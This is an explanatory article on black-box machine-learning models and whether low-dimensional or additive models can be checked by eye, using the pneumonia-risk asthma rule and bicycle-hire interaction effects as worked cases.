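# Black-box machine-learning models and whether models with fewer dimensions can be checked by eye

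## What makes a model a black box, and why fewer dimensions might help

A black box is a machine-learning model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because the model is secret, too complex, or both. This matters outside computer science because lenders, courts and hospitals use models to decide who gets credit, who stays in custody and who needs treatment first. Some researchers build separate tools to explain a finished model. Others would rather use models that people can follow from the start. One way to make such a model is to give it few dimensions, so that a person can draw everything it does and look for mistakes in the drawing.

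### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function: it takes in numbers and gives back a prediction. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, writes this as f(X) = Y, where X stands for the input variables and Y for the output. An input variable is one measured quantity, such as a person's age. Take an invented model that predicts a home's monthly heating bill in euros from two input variables, the floor area in square metres and the month's average outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius:

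bill = 60 + 1.2 × area − 5 × temperature

For a home of 80 square metres in a month that averages 4 degrees, the formula gives 60 + 96 − 20, or 136 euros. The numbers 60, 1.2 and −5 are the model's parameters. A learning algorithm sets them by adjusting them until the model's predictions are close to the right answers for past cases, which in this example are homes' actual bills.

A neural network is also a function with learned parameters, made up of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the layer before it by a separate weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output on. One neuron is hardly more complicated than the heating formula, but a network may have millions of them.

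Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on cases held out of training. This test misses any fault that the training and test cases share. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for understandable models to the gap between measured scores and the consequences of errors in real use. A later magazine version of the essay gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball. It would still score well on held-out pictures from the same collection, and only someone who could see what it was doing would know it would fail on a pumpkin.

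### Where opacity comes from

A model is a black box when it is opaque. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or public agency keeps the model to itself, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is the observer's lack of training, since reading code and mathematics is a specialist skill. The third is the model's scale and the way it combines its inputs, which even an expert with the full code and every parameter cannot reason through.

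Disclosure would address secrecy, and teaching or a hired expert would address the lack of training. Neither would do much for an expert who has full access to the model and still cannot follow it. Fewer dimensions mainly help that expert. If a landlord used the heating formula and refused to publish it, it would be a black box to the tenants despite having only two input variables. Having so few inputs would still give the tenants some help. If they knew the formula was linear and could get its predictions for three suitably different homes and months, they could solve for all three parameters.

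Philosophers have not agreed on how much the word "opacity" should cover. Beisbart (2026) describes two options. It could be an umbrella term for the various difficulties people have with machine learning, or it could be reserved for one specific problem that largely explains those difficulties. Burrell's list fits the umbrella use. It also shows that whether a model is a black box depends on the person, since a developer may understand a model that is opaque to the doctor who acts on its output.

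### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguished three meanings of transparency, the opposite of opacity. The strictest is simulatability, the degree to which a person can take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The heating formula meets this standard because a person can work it out with a pencil. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that human cognition is so limited that disagreement about it can span only several orders of magnitude.

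Simulatability can mean that a person can grasp the whole model, or only that they can follow how it reaches a single prediction. The two can differ in a decision tree, which reaches each prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep can have 2^20, or 1,048,576, end points, yet a person could follow one case through it in a minute or two without ever getting an overview of the rest.

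Decomposability, a weaker demand, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning, as the 1.2 in the heating formula means euros per square metre. Even a short model can fail this test if its developers use inputs that are anonymised or too heavily processed to recognise. Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's remaining sense, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results) will reach a unique solution. Lipton noted that deep neural networks, which have many layers, have no comparable guarantee.

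Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with 10,000 input variables needs 10,000 multiplications for each prediction, too many for anyone to hold in mind. A network with two inputs, three neurons and one output has only 13 parameters, so it is more transparent by the test of simulatability. Lipton made the same point about unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees. A deep network can also be more decomposable than a linear model, because developers often have to give the linear model heavily engineered inputs to match the network's accuracy, whereas the network can work on raw inputs that people recognise. Whether a person can follow a model therefore depends rather little on its family and a good deal on its size.

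### The argument for looking

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, counts Chris Olah among the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box of neural networks. In the blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), Olah observed that deep networks are hard to understand in general but much easier to explore when each layer has only a few neurons. The obvious way to visualise any classifier, Olah wrote, is to look at how it classifies every possible data point. A later post on the same blog, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), said of networks with two or three neurons in each layer, "If we have a question about what it is doing, we can just look."

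Olah was writing about understanding. To turn the observation into a case for safer models takes one more step, from understanding a model to finding what is wrong with it. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A person can draw the whole of a function of one or two input variables, as a curve or as a surface.
2. A person who sees the whole drawing can tell what the model does.
3. A person who can tell what the model does can find its faults.

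If all three hold, people can check a model of one or two input variables by eye.

The claim about drawing is nearly a mathematical fact. However, any drawing samples the function at a finite number of points, so it could miss odd behavior in a narrow gap between them. For smooth functions, sampling more closely spaced points solves this problem.

Mathematics cannot establish that a viewer can tell what the model does, because the viewer may misread an axis or miss a dip in a curve. Only experiments with people can show how often that happens.

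The step from understanding a model to finding its faults is the weakest, as the heating formula shows. Its graph is a tilted plane that drops below zero at one corner, where a home of 50 square metres in a month that averages 30 degrees gets a predicted bill of −30 euros. Anyone who looks at the graph will notice that error. But if each degree really saves 8 euros and the formula uses 5, the graph shows the 5 accurately and nothing in it suggests that the number is wrong. To find this fault, a viewer must already know something about heating.

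Räz distinguishes understanding of a model, which means knowing how the function behaves, from understanding with a model, which means using it to learn about the world. The second kind depends on whether the model represents the world well. A drawing of the function directly provides the first kind, but finding faults in the model nearly always requires some of the second.

Having few input variables can make a model easier to misread. Lipton pointed out that a linear model may link vaccination to either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The people most likely to catch flu may also be the most likely to get vaccinated, so if a developer drops age and health from the inputs to keep the model small, vaccination can look harmful. A viewer would see the upward slope clearly and could easily conclude, wrongly,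 that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

### How fast the drawing grows

The reason for stopping at one or two input variables is that each added input multiplies the number of combinations to check. At ten values per input, one input takes ten evaluations. Two inputs take 10 × 10, or 100, which make a small heat map, and three take 1,000. A medical risk model may well have 46 input variables, which would take 10^46 evaluations. A computer that performed a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^20 years, more than twenty billion times the age of the universe. Even if each of the 46 inputs could only be yes or no, there would still be 2^46 combinations, or about 70 trillion.

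Somebody also has to look at the results of the evaluations. A heat map displays two inputs while the other 44 stay fixed, so covering every combination of settings for those 44 would take 10^44 heat maps for a single pair of inputs.

Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. They usually mean that a learning algorithm would need an impossible amount of data to cover the space. Olah (2022) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the curse also limits human understanding, since nobody has an exponential amount of time. People can fully understand small experimental networks because having few inputs keeps the space small, an approach Olah describes as "dodging the problem".

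A checker needs to know only how the model treats patients who could exist, which rules out most of the 10^46 combinations but still leaves too many for a person to look at. Age, pulse and blood pressure tend to move together, but even if the 46 variables amounted to only ten independent ones, the grid would have ten billion points. Considering only realistic inputs helps less with images and language. Olah once put a lot of hope in this idea but came to think it insufficient for them. In any natural photograph, a new object could enter from any side of the frame, so even realistic images vary in an enormous number of independent ways.

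### Few inputs, few internal values, few parameters

So far "dimension" has mostly meant the number of input variables. More generally, it is the number of independent quantities needed to specify a point. For a model, we can count the inputs, the internal values that the neurons of a layer produce on the way to the output, or the parameters. A model can be small by one count and large by another, as four simple cases show.

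| Model | Input variables | Neurons in the hidden layer | Parameters | Can a person draw the whole function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 46 | none | 47 | No |
| Network with a wide hidden layer | 2 | 100 | 401 | Yes |
| Network with a narrow hidden layer | 46 | 2 | 97 | No |
| Decision tree with two splits on different variables | 46, of which it uses 2 | none | 7 | Yes |

Whether the whole function fits in one picture depends only on how many inputs the model actually uses. The network with 100 hidden neurons has by far the most parameters of the four, but a heat map of 100 squares gives a fair picture of it. Anyone can plot the narrow network's internal state as a dot on a page, but the plot doesn't show how the network turned 46 measurements into that dot.

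Olah's examples were small, with points on a flat plane as inputs and two or three neurons per layer. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* also shows that a network with two neurons in each layer cannot completely separate a disc of points in one class from a surrounding ring of points in another, however many layers it has. Each layer either stretches and bends the plane without tearing or folding it, which leaves the disc inside the ring, or flattens the plane onto a line or a point, which mixes the classes. (The proof covers neurons whose output rises smoothly and steadily with their input.) The output layer can draw only a straight line, and no straight line divides a disc from a ring around it. In Olah's trial, such a network stopped improving at 80% accuracy. With a third neuron the task is trivial, because the network can lift the disc out of the plane and pass a flat sheet between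 the two classes. The third neuron doesn't make the result harder to check by eye, since the function still has two inputs and fits in one picture.

Ren and Lim (2026) later extended this to three dimensions in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. They limited every layer to three internal values so that they could track how shapes change from layer to layer, and they studied classes of data that interlock like the links of a chain. According to the paper's lay summary, a plain network can never separate such rings, no matter how deep it is or how long it trains. Networks can separate them if they have connections that skip layers, the attention mechanism of modern language models, or neurons whose response curves both rise and fall. Adding width is simpler. Ren and Lim note that raising the dimension simplifies almost any tangle and that every knot can be undone in four dimensions,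 but people can see only three.

That leaves anyone who wants to look inside a wide network with the option of reducing its dimensions first, for instance by projecting its internal values onto a plane. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objected that this reduction is already an interpretation, made before the viewer sees anything. The viewer then judges the projection, which may differ from the model in ways that matter. Olah also became less enthusiastic about studying the shapes of internal data, writing in a 2025 online discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* that a decade of effort had brought limited progress. Olah had found more success in treating concepts as directions in a network's internal space and tracing how those concepts connect.

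### Reading a model that is too large to draw

The full grid count applies to someone who can only try inputs and note outputs. Someone who has the model's parameters may do much better. Olah compared this to a programmer working out what an unfamiliar program does by reading its code, which is a compact description of its behaviour, rather than running it on every possible input. Similarly, 47 parameters determine all 10^46 answers of a linear model with 46 inputs. Having the parameters helps only if a person can understand them.

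Räz gives the most careful account of why people can read some models. A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where β is a constant and each w is the weight of one input. Räz lists several properties that help. The graph is a flat surface, which a person can picture for one or two inputs. Each weight states directly how strongly its input counts. The contributions simply add up, so that nobody needs to know a home's floor area to say what one degree of warmth does to its predicted heating bill. And the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. That last property is unique to linear models, and it lets a person who has seen how the model behaves at one point infer how it behaves at all others.

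A decision tree doesn't allow such an inference, because its behaviour in one region reveals nothing about the next. People understand it from the top down. Its questions split the space of inputs into boxes, each with one prediction, and the branching diagram shows which answers lead to each box. The diagram works as well for 46 inputs as for two, provided that the tree is small. A tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, but then it is as unreadable as the data. Räz concludes that linear models and trees are readable in different ways, and that no single mathematical property, such as smoothness, accounts for both.

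Räz accepts that a model generally becomes less interpretable as the number of its input variables rises. Interpretability also depends on the model's size, how sharply its output curves as any one variable changes, and how much the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. A model can do well on some of these factors and badly on others. A fairly small decision tree may make the effect of one variable depend on several others, which should make it harder to interpret, but it does so through yes-or-no questions that people follow easily. Deep networks do badly on all four factors.

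Räz finds it implausible that a linear model becomes unreadable just because it is too large to draw. Lipton had warned that a linear model with very many inputs loses its simulatability. Räz agrees that people may lose their overall grasp of such a model, but treats this as a matter of degree that affects every kind of model. Räz's description seems better, because people can still check parts of a model after it has grown too large to grasp as a whole. A doctor reading a list of 46 weights can still spot one with the wrong sign, but may overlook two large weights that nearly cancel because their variables rise and fall together.

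A plot does not have to show the whole model at once, which weakens the case for restricting a model to two input variables. With the more flexible models that Räz examined, people use the form of the function to split it into parts, then plot each part separately. If a model with 46 inputs is a sum of 46 separate curves, plotting each curve at ten values takes 460 evaluations, and a person can look at every curve in an afternoon.

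## Pneumonia risk: a dangerous rule found by reading graphs

One model that predicts which patients with pneumonia will die represents its 46 input variables as separate curves. The work behind it began in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify patients who could safely recover at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the cost of a hospital case at $7,517 in 1994 and that of home treatment at $421 at most. The researchers trained several kinds of model on past patients' records, hoping that doctors would consult the best one before deciding whom to admit.

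### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model whose total is converted into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The project's researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

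The reason came from another of the models, which consisted of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one program that generated a large set of plausible rules from the records of 9,847 inpatients, and a second that chose among them, treating a death in the "low risk" group as a much worse error than a needless "high risk" label. A doctor can read and judge such rules. One in the paper assigns low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

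The pattern was real. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model trained on those records correctly predicts few deaths among asthmatics. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

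The project's members reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) had already acknowledged that it was hard to inspect what its own network, with about 600 weights, had learned, or to add medical expertise that the data lacked. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the one weight responsible and change it.

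The project gave up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Both scores come from a dataset of 2,287 patients on which the models predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 that logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules, which was statistically indistinguishable from the network's 0.863. On the project's larger dataset, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

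### From a sum to a set of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger dataset, with its 14,199 adult inpatients and 46 input variables. Of these patients, 1,542 had died. This time they trained additive models, which add up separate contributions from the inputs. In a generalised additive model, or GAM, each contribution depends on one variable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

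Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows what one variable contributes. The function g converts the probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the contributions can add up to any number while the probability stays between 0 and 1. If every f is a straight line, the formula is logistic regression.

A GA2M also includes contributions from pairs of variables:

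g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term depends on two variables, so a person can draw it as a heat map, with one variable along each axis and colour showing the contribution. With 46 variables there are 46 × 45 / 2, or 1,035, pairs. The training procedure first fits the best model without pairs, then ranks the pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. It kept ten, so the finished model had 56 terms, which can be drawn as 46 single-variable graphs and 10 heat maps.

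The shape functions combine many small decision trees, so they can change suddenly as well as gradually. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data and used the spread of the results to draw error bars.

The age curve, for example, lies at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and at about 0.35 for those 85 and over. This difference of 0.6 in log-odds multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A patient under 50 with a 10% risk of dying has odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. An otherwise identical patient of 85 has odds of 0.20, or a risk of about 17%. If the younger patient's risk were 50%, the same difference in age would raise it to about 65%. The number of percentage points a variable adds to the risk therefore depends on everything else about the patient, and a reader can't get it from the height of the curve alone.

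Even when patients are otherwise identical, a reader who looks only at the age curve will misjudge the effect of age for those with cancer, because age also appears in some of the heat maps. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest and then declines, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

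The additive models were also the most accurate that Caruana and colleagues tried on these data.

| Model | Form | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One weight per input term | 0.843 |
| Random forest | Average of many decision trees | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | Sum of many decision trees, trained in sequence | 0.849 |
| GAM | 46 single-variable graphs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 46 single-variable graphs and 10 heat maps | 0.857 |

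The differences are small, and other datasets may rank the models differently, but here the readable model performed no worse than the less readable ones. Part of its gain over logistic regression came from fitting the shape of each curve to the data. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous variable into ranges, such as ages 64–68 and 84–88. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

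### What the graphs showed

The second graph in the published set is for asthma. The variable has only two values, so the graph is a single step, down to a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. The additive model showed this pattern as plainly as the rule learner had in the 1990s.

The asthma finding is weak evidence that people can spot errors by looking at graphs, because Caruana had worked on the original project and already knew about the asthma problem. Two other graphs are better evidence. They showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody in the 1990s project had recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive treatment, and recommended further investigation before removing or editing the terms. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends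 Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana added heart disease and an obstructed airway to the conditions that look protective.

The heart-rate graph exposed a fault in the data. Its curve was high for very slow and very fast hearts but flat between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found that the dataset contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was recorded as zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. If someone entered a heart rate of 80 as 80, the model would therefore use a part of the curve that no patient's data had shaped. Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, had warned eighteen years earlier, in a note in their 1997 paper, that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

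The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump may come from retirement at around 65, which brings changes in activity and health insurance. They were less sure about the second, which might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or might be an accident of training. The experts' age bands would have hidden both jumps, which fall inside the bands 64–68 and 84–88. In a talk, Caruana treated jumps at round numbers as a warning sign, "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". The drop after 100 fits that description less well, since few patients were that old and the error bars were wide enough for the true risk to be flat.

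Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) later presented a tool for editing GAMs in *GAM Changer*. They found the drop after 100 in a GAM and also in two black boxes, a random forest and XGBoost (a widely used method that combines many trees). All three models had nearly the same AUC on the pneumonia data, but the drop was harder to detect in the black boxes.

Fifty-six graphs are few enough for a doctor to go through. The second model in the 2015 paper, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 input variables and 4,456 terms. At a minute per graph, reading it would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues showed only three patients and, for each, the six terms that raised that patient's predicted risk the most. This helps a doctor understand a single prediction, but it is a poor way to find a fault like the asthma rule, because terms that wrongly lower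 a patient's predicted risk would come at the bottom of such a list.

### Who can tell that a pattern is wrong

Having cancer raises the predicted risk and having asthma lowers it. Both graphs are single steps, and their shapes don't show which rule is sensible and which is dangerous. A doctor notices the asthma graph because it contradicts medical knowledge. A reader without that knowledge would see that the model treats asthma as protective and might well believe it.

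Even a doctor cannot tell from the graph why the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. None of the 46 variables records what treatment a patient received, so the model cannot separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care. Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower risk to direct admission to intensive care. A 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal gives a broader explanation, which is that people with asthma seek help as soon as they notice symptoms and then receive high-quality care.

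Later studies of other infections suggest that intensive care may not fully explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of people with severe sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. All of these patients were critically ill, so admission to intensive care is unlikely to explain the difference. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that among those in hospital, the odds of death were 27% lower for people with asthma. Neither result shows that asthma protects patients, since the groups may differ in age, earlier treatment or other respects. But the results make it harder to say how much of the pneumonia pattern came from intensive care, and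 therefore what the correct graph would look like.

The project's members could have seen the problem from the source of the data, without any graph. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that their records covered only inpatients, so relying on any model trained on them meant assuming that patients who rarely died in hospital would be no more likely to die at home. That assumption is likely to fail for asthmatics. The project's members had therefore described the general fault in advance, and they learned from the readable rule which patients it could hurt.

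Testing the network on held-out patients could not have revealed the danger. In the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues, the network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 patients home, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network seems to do slightly better, but 132 of its 394 patients had received hospital care, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

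Whether the asthma term is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana's talk describes the unedited model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, so a low predicted risk for asthmatics is right if they normally get excellent care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, so only the hospital would have reason to change the graph, even though it is accurate.

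### Editing the model by hand

An additive model makes it easy to change a term that someone has decided is wrong. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They centre every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole up or down.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) made such edits to a model of the pneumonia data. A machine-learning researcher made the changes during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they called conservative because asthmatics arguably should get a higher risk than average. They replaced the steep rise between ages 81 and 87 with a straight line, because the model might otherwise deny care to people just below the jump. They also raised the risk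 curve after age 100 to the level of slightly younger patients.

The edit for people over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, including two survivors whose predictions changed from correct to false alarms. The software also showed that a disproportionate share of those affected were women, who live longer on average. Changing the predictions for so few patients barely affects overall accuracy, so an editor can learn little from it about whether an edit is good or harmful.

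Editors also have to decide whether false alarms or missed cases are worse. In a model of sepsis risk in children, the physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors. Wang and colleagues note that they might lower the predicted risk instead in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

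People can agree on what a curve shows and still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Its curve showed a lower predicted chance of repayment for people with almost no debt than for people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts often have little experience of credit. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept it, and another wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried about how easy the editing was: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

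### What one edit leaves behind

Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect of asthmatics' better care, because other variables may carry part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better care lowers asthmatics' log-odds of death by 0.3 and that most asthmatics in the data wheeze. Training might then give −0.2 to asthma and −0.1 to wheezing, which is also among the 46 variables. With the asthma term deleted, the model would still wrongly lower a wheezing asthmatic's log-odds by 0.1, and the small step in the wheezing graph may not look odd to anyone.

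Leaving asthma out of the training data would probably make this worse, since the wheezing term could then absorb more of the effect. In his talk, Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect variables in the model during training, so that their own graphs show as much of the bias as possible, and then editing those graphs. This should concentrate the effect in the asthma term, but some of it may still be in other terms. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing variables and retraining would change the graphs of correlated variables that remain in the model.

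The asthma variable overlaps with another of the 46 variables, which counts how many diseases a patient has. Asthma is one of the ten diseases counted, according to the list in the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues, so every asthmatic scores one higher than they would without asthma. In the published graph, a count of zero lowers the risk, which then rises slowly from one disease to three. An asthmatic with no other disease therefore gets a small increase from the count and a decrease from the asthma term. The asthma graph alone exaggerates how much asthma lowers the model's predicted risk. The small increase remains after the edit, and keeping it errs on the side of caution in this case.

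Software can also adjust the rest of the model to fit an edit. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method in which a user requests a new shape for one curve and the computer updates the others, which change only slightly in the paper's examples. This is useful for smoothing away an accidental jump while keeping the model accurate. For asthma it could be counterproductive, because the old records still show asthmatics surviving, and adjusting the other curves to fit those records could move the deleted effect into them.

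Researchers can't tell from the 14,199 records whether an edited model still underrates the danger to asthmatics, because the records cover only inpatients and not comparable asthmatics who stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues ruled out assigning patients to home or hospital at random, because some severely ill people would be sent home. They proposed giving the model to randomly selected doctors and comparing how their patients fared with other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources without harming their patients. Such a trial can reveal harm from a faulty model even if nobody can read the model, but only after patients have been exposed to the fault.

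## Bicycle hire: what graphs of one or two variables miss or obscure

Building the pneumonia model from parts that can each be drawn as a graph did not make it less accurate, but bicycle hire is a harder case. The Bikeshare dataset covers a public hire scheme in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Each of its 17,379 records gives the number of bicycles hired in one hour, along with 13 input variables such as the hour, the month, the temperature and whether it was a working day.

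Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several kinds of model on these data. The table gives each model's root-mean-square error, a measure of its typical error in bicycles per hour that counts large errors more heavily. EBM (Explainable Boosting Machine) is a software package that fits additive models like the one for pneumonia.

| Model | What a reader has to inspect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 13 weights | 141.9 |
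| EBM without pair terms | 13 curves | 99.8 |
| Koike's model | 15 maps, each with one hill or valley | 66.0 |
| EBM with pair terms | 13 curves and about 65 heat maps | 49.4 |

Letting each variable's effect follow a curve instead of a straight line removes almost a third of the linear model's error. Adding unrestricted heat maps then halves the remaining error, but gives the reader six times as many graphs.

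### Why one curve per variable fails

If a model has only one curve for the hour, its prediction must change by the same number of bicycles between 8 and 10 am every day, but the real change depends on whether people are going to work. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model with two curves for the hour, one for working days and one for days off. Between 8 and 10 am, its prediction falls by 353 bicycles on a working day, as the commute ends, and rises by 134 on a day off.

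At 8 am, the hour adds 246 bicycles on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. If five days in seven are working days, the average of the two is about +141. A model that used this average would predict 105 bicycles too few on a working day and 263 too many on a day off. A separate graph for "working day" cannot fix this, because it shifts the prediction by the same amount at every hour.

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, found that the strongest interaction in their bicycle model was between hour and working day. Another pair term raised predicted hires on cold mornings and hot afternoons. Their additive models had errors of about 100 without pair terms and about 50 with them, close to Koike's results.

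Pairs of variables do not capture everything either. In the same tests by Chang and colleagues, a random forest had an error of 42.2 and a neural network built from decision trees had an error of 36.2. Some of the remaining gap may come from effects that involve three variables at once. For example, when the model with separate hour curves was allowed more splits, it produced an hour curve just for working days in the second year. A heat map has only two axes, so it cannot show how hour, working day and year act together.

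### Two switches with flat graphs

The smallest example of an interaction has two switches and a lamp that lights when exactly one of them is on.

| First switch | Second switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| On | On | 0 |

Suppose each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The lamp then lights half the time whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true for the second, so the graph for each switch is flat at 0.5. A reader who saw only these graphs would conclude that neither switch mattered. The best additive model without pair terms always predicts 0.5, although anyone who knows both positions can predict perfectly whether the lamp is lit.

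The graphs are flat only because each switch is on half the time. If the second switch were on 90% of the time, the lamp would light 90% of the time when the first was off and 10% of the time when it was on. The first switch's graph would drop steeply, even though the wiring was the same. The shape of a curve therefore depends both on how the variable works and on how often other conditions occur in the data.

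A heat map of the two switches solves this problem but creates another, which Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Suppose a lamp lights only when both switches are on. One correct model has two flat curves and a heat map with a 1 in the "both on" square and 0 elsewhere. Another starts from 0.25, adds 0.25 for each switch that is on and subtracts 0.25 for each that is off. Its heat map adds 0.25 if the switches match and subtracts 0.25 if they differ. This gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 when both are on, and 0 for the other three combinations. The two models always give the same output, but a reader would conclude from the first that neither switch had any effect of its own, and from the second that each made the lamp more likely to light.

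Lengerich and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a procedure they call purification. A program subtracts the average of each row and column from the heat map and adds it to the matching curve, repeating until every row and column average is zero. The predictions stay the same, and the heat map keeps only what the curves cannot express. The program must weight the averages by how common each combination of values is, so the result depends on an estimate of the data's distribution. When Lengerich and colleagues purified models of real datasets, some graphs changed so much that they contradicted the originals.

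### More heat maps than a person can check

The 13 bicycle variables form 78 pairs, compared with 1,035 for the 46 pneumonia variables. Looking at 1,035 heat maps for a minute each would take more than 17 hours. The 46 variables also form 15,180 groups of three, none of which fits on a single heat map.

Developers therefore keep only some of the pairs. The pneumonia model has heat maps for ten pairs, so it cannot represent the joint effects of the other 1,025, and a reader cannot inspect them. The choice of pairs can also be unstable. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the standard selection method to choose eight pairs from samples of different sizes. The pairs chosen from samples of 100 to 400 records overlapped by only 55–60% with those chosen from 500. Two variables may therefore interact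 even if the model has no heat map for them.

Even a modest number of heat maps makes it hard to follow one variable's effect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* examines a bicycle-hire model in which the hour appears in one curve and seven heat maps. A reader must combine all eight to learn how the prediction changes between 8 and 10 am. On working days, it fell by 257 to 430 bicycles in the middle 90% of records, depending on the other variables.

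The same paper reports an online study in which 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour. They got 54% right using separate curves for different conditions and 34% using a curve with heat maps. The 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning got 65% and 31% respectively. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference, but 34% is still a poor score for graphs that are supposed to make a model transparent.

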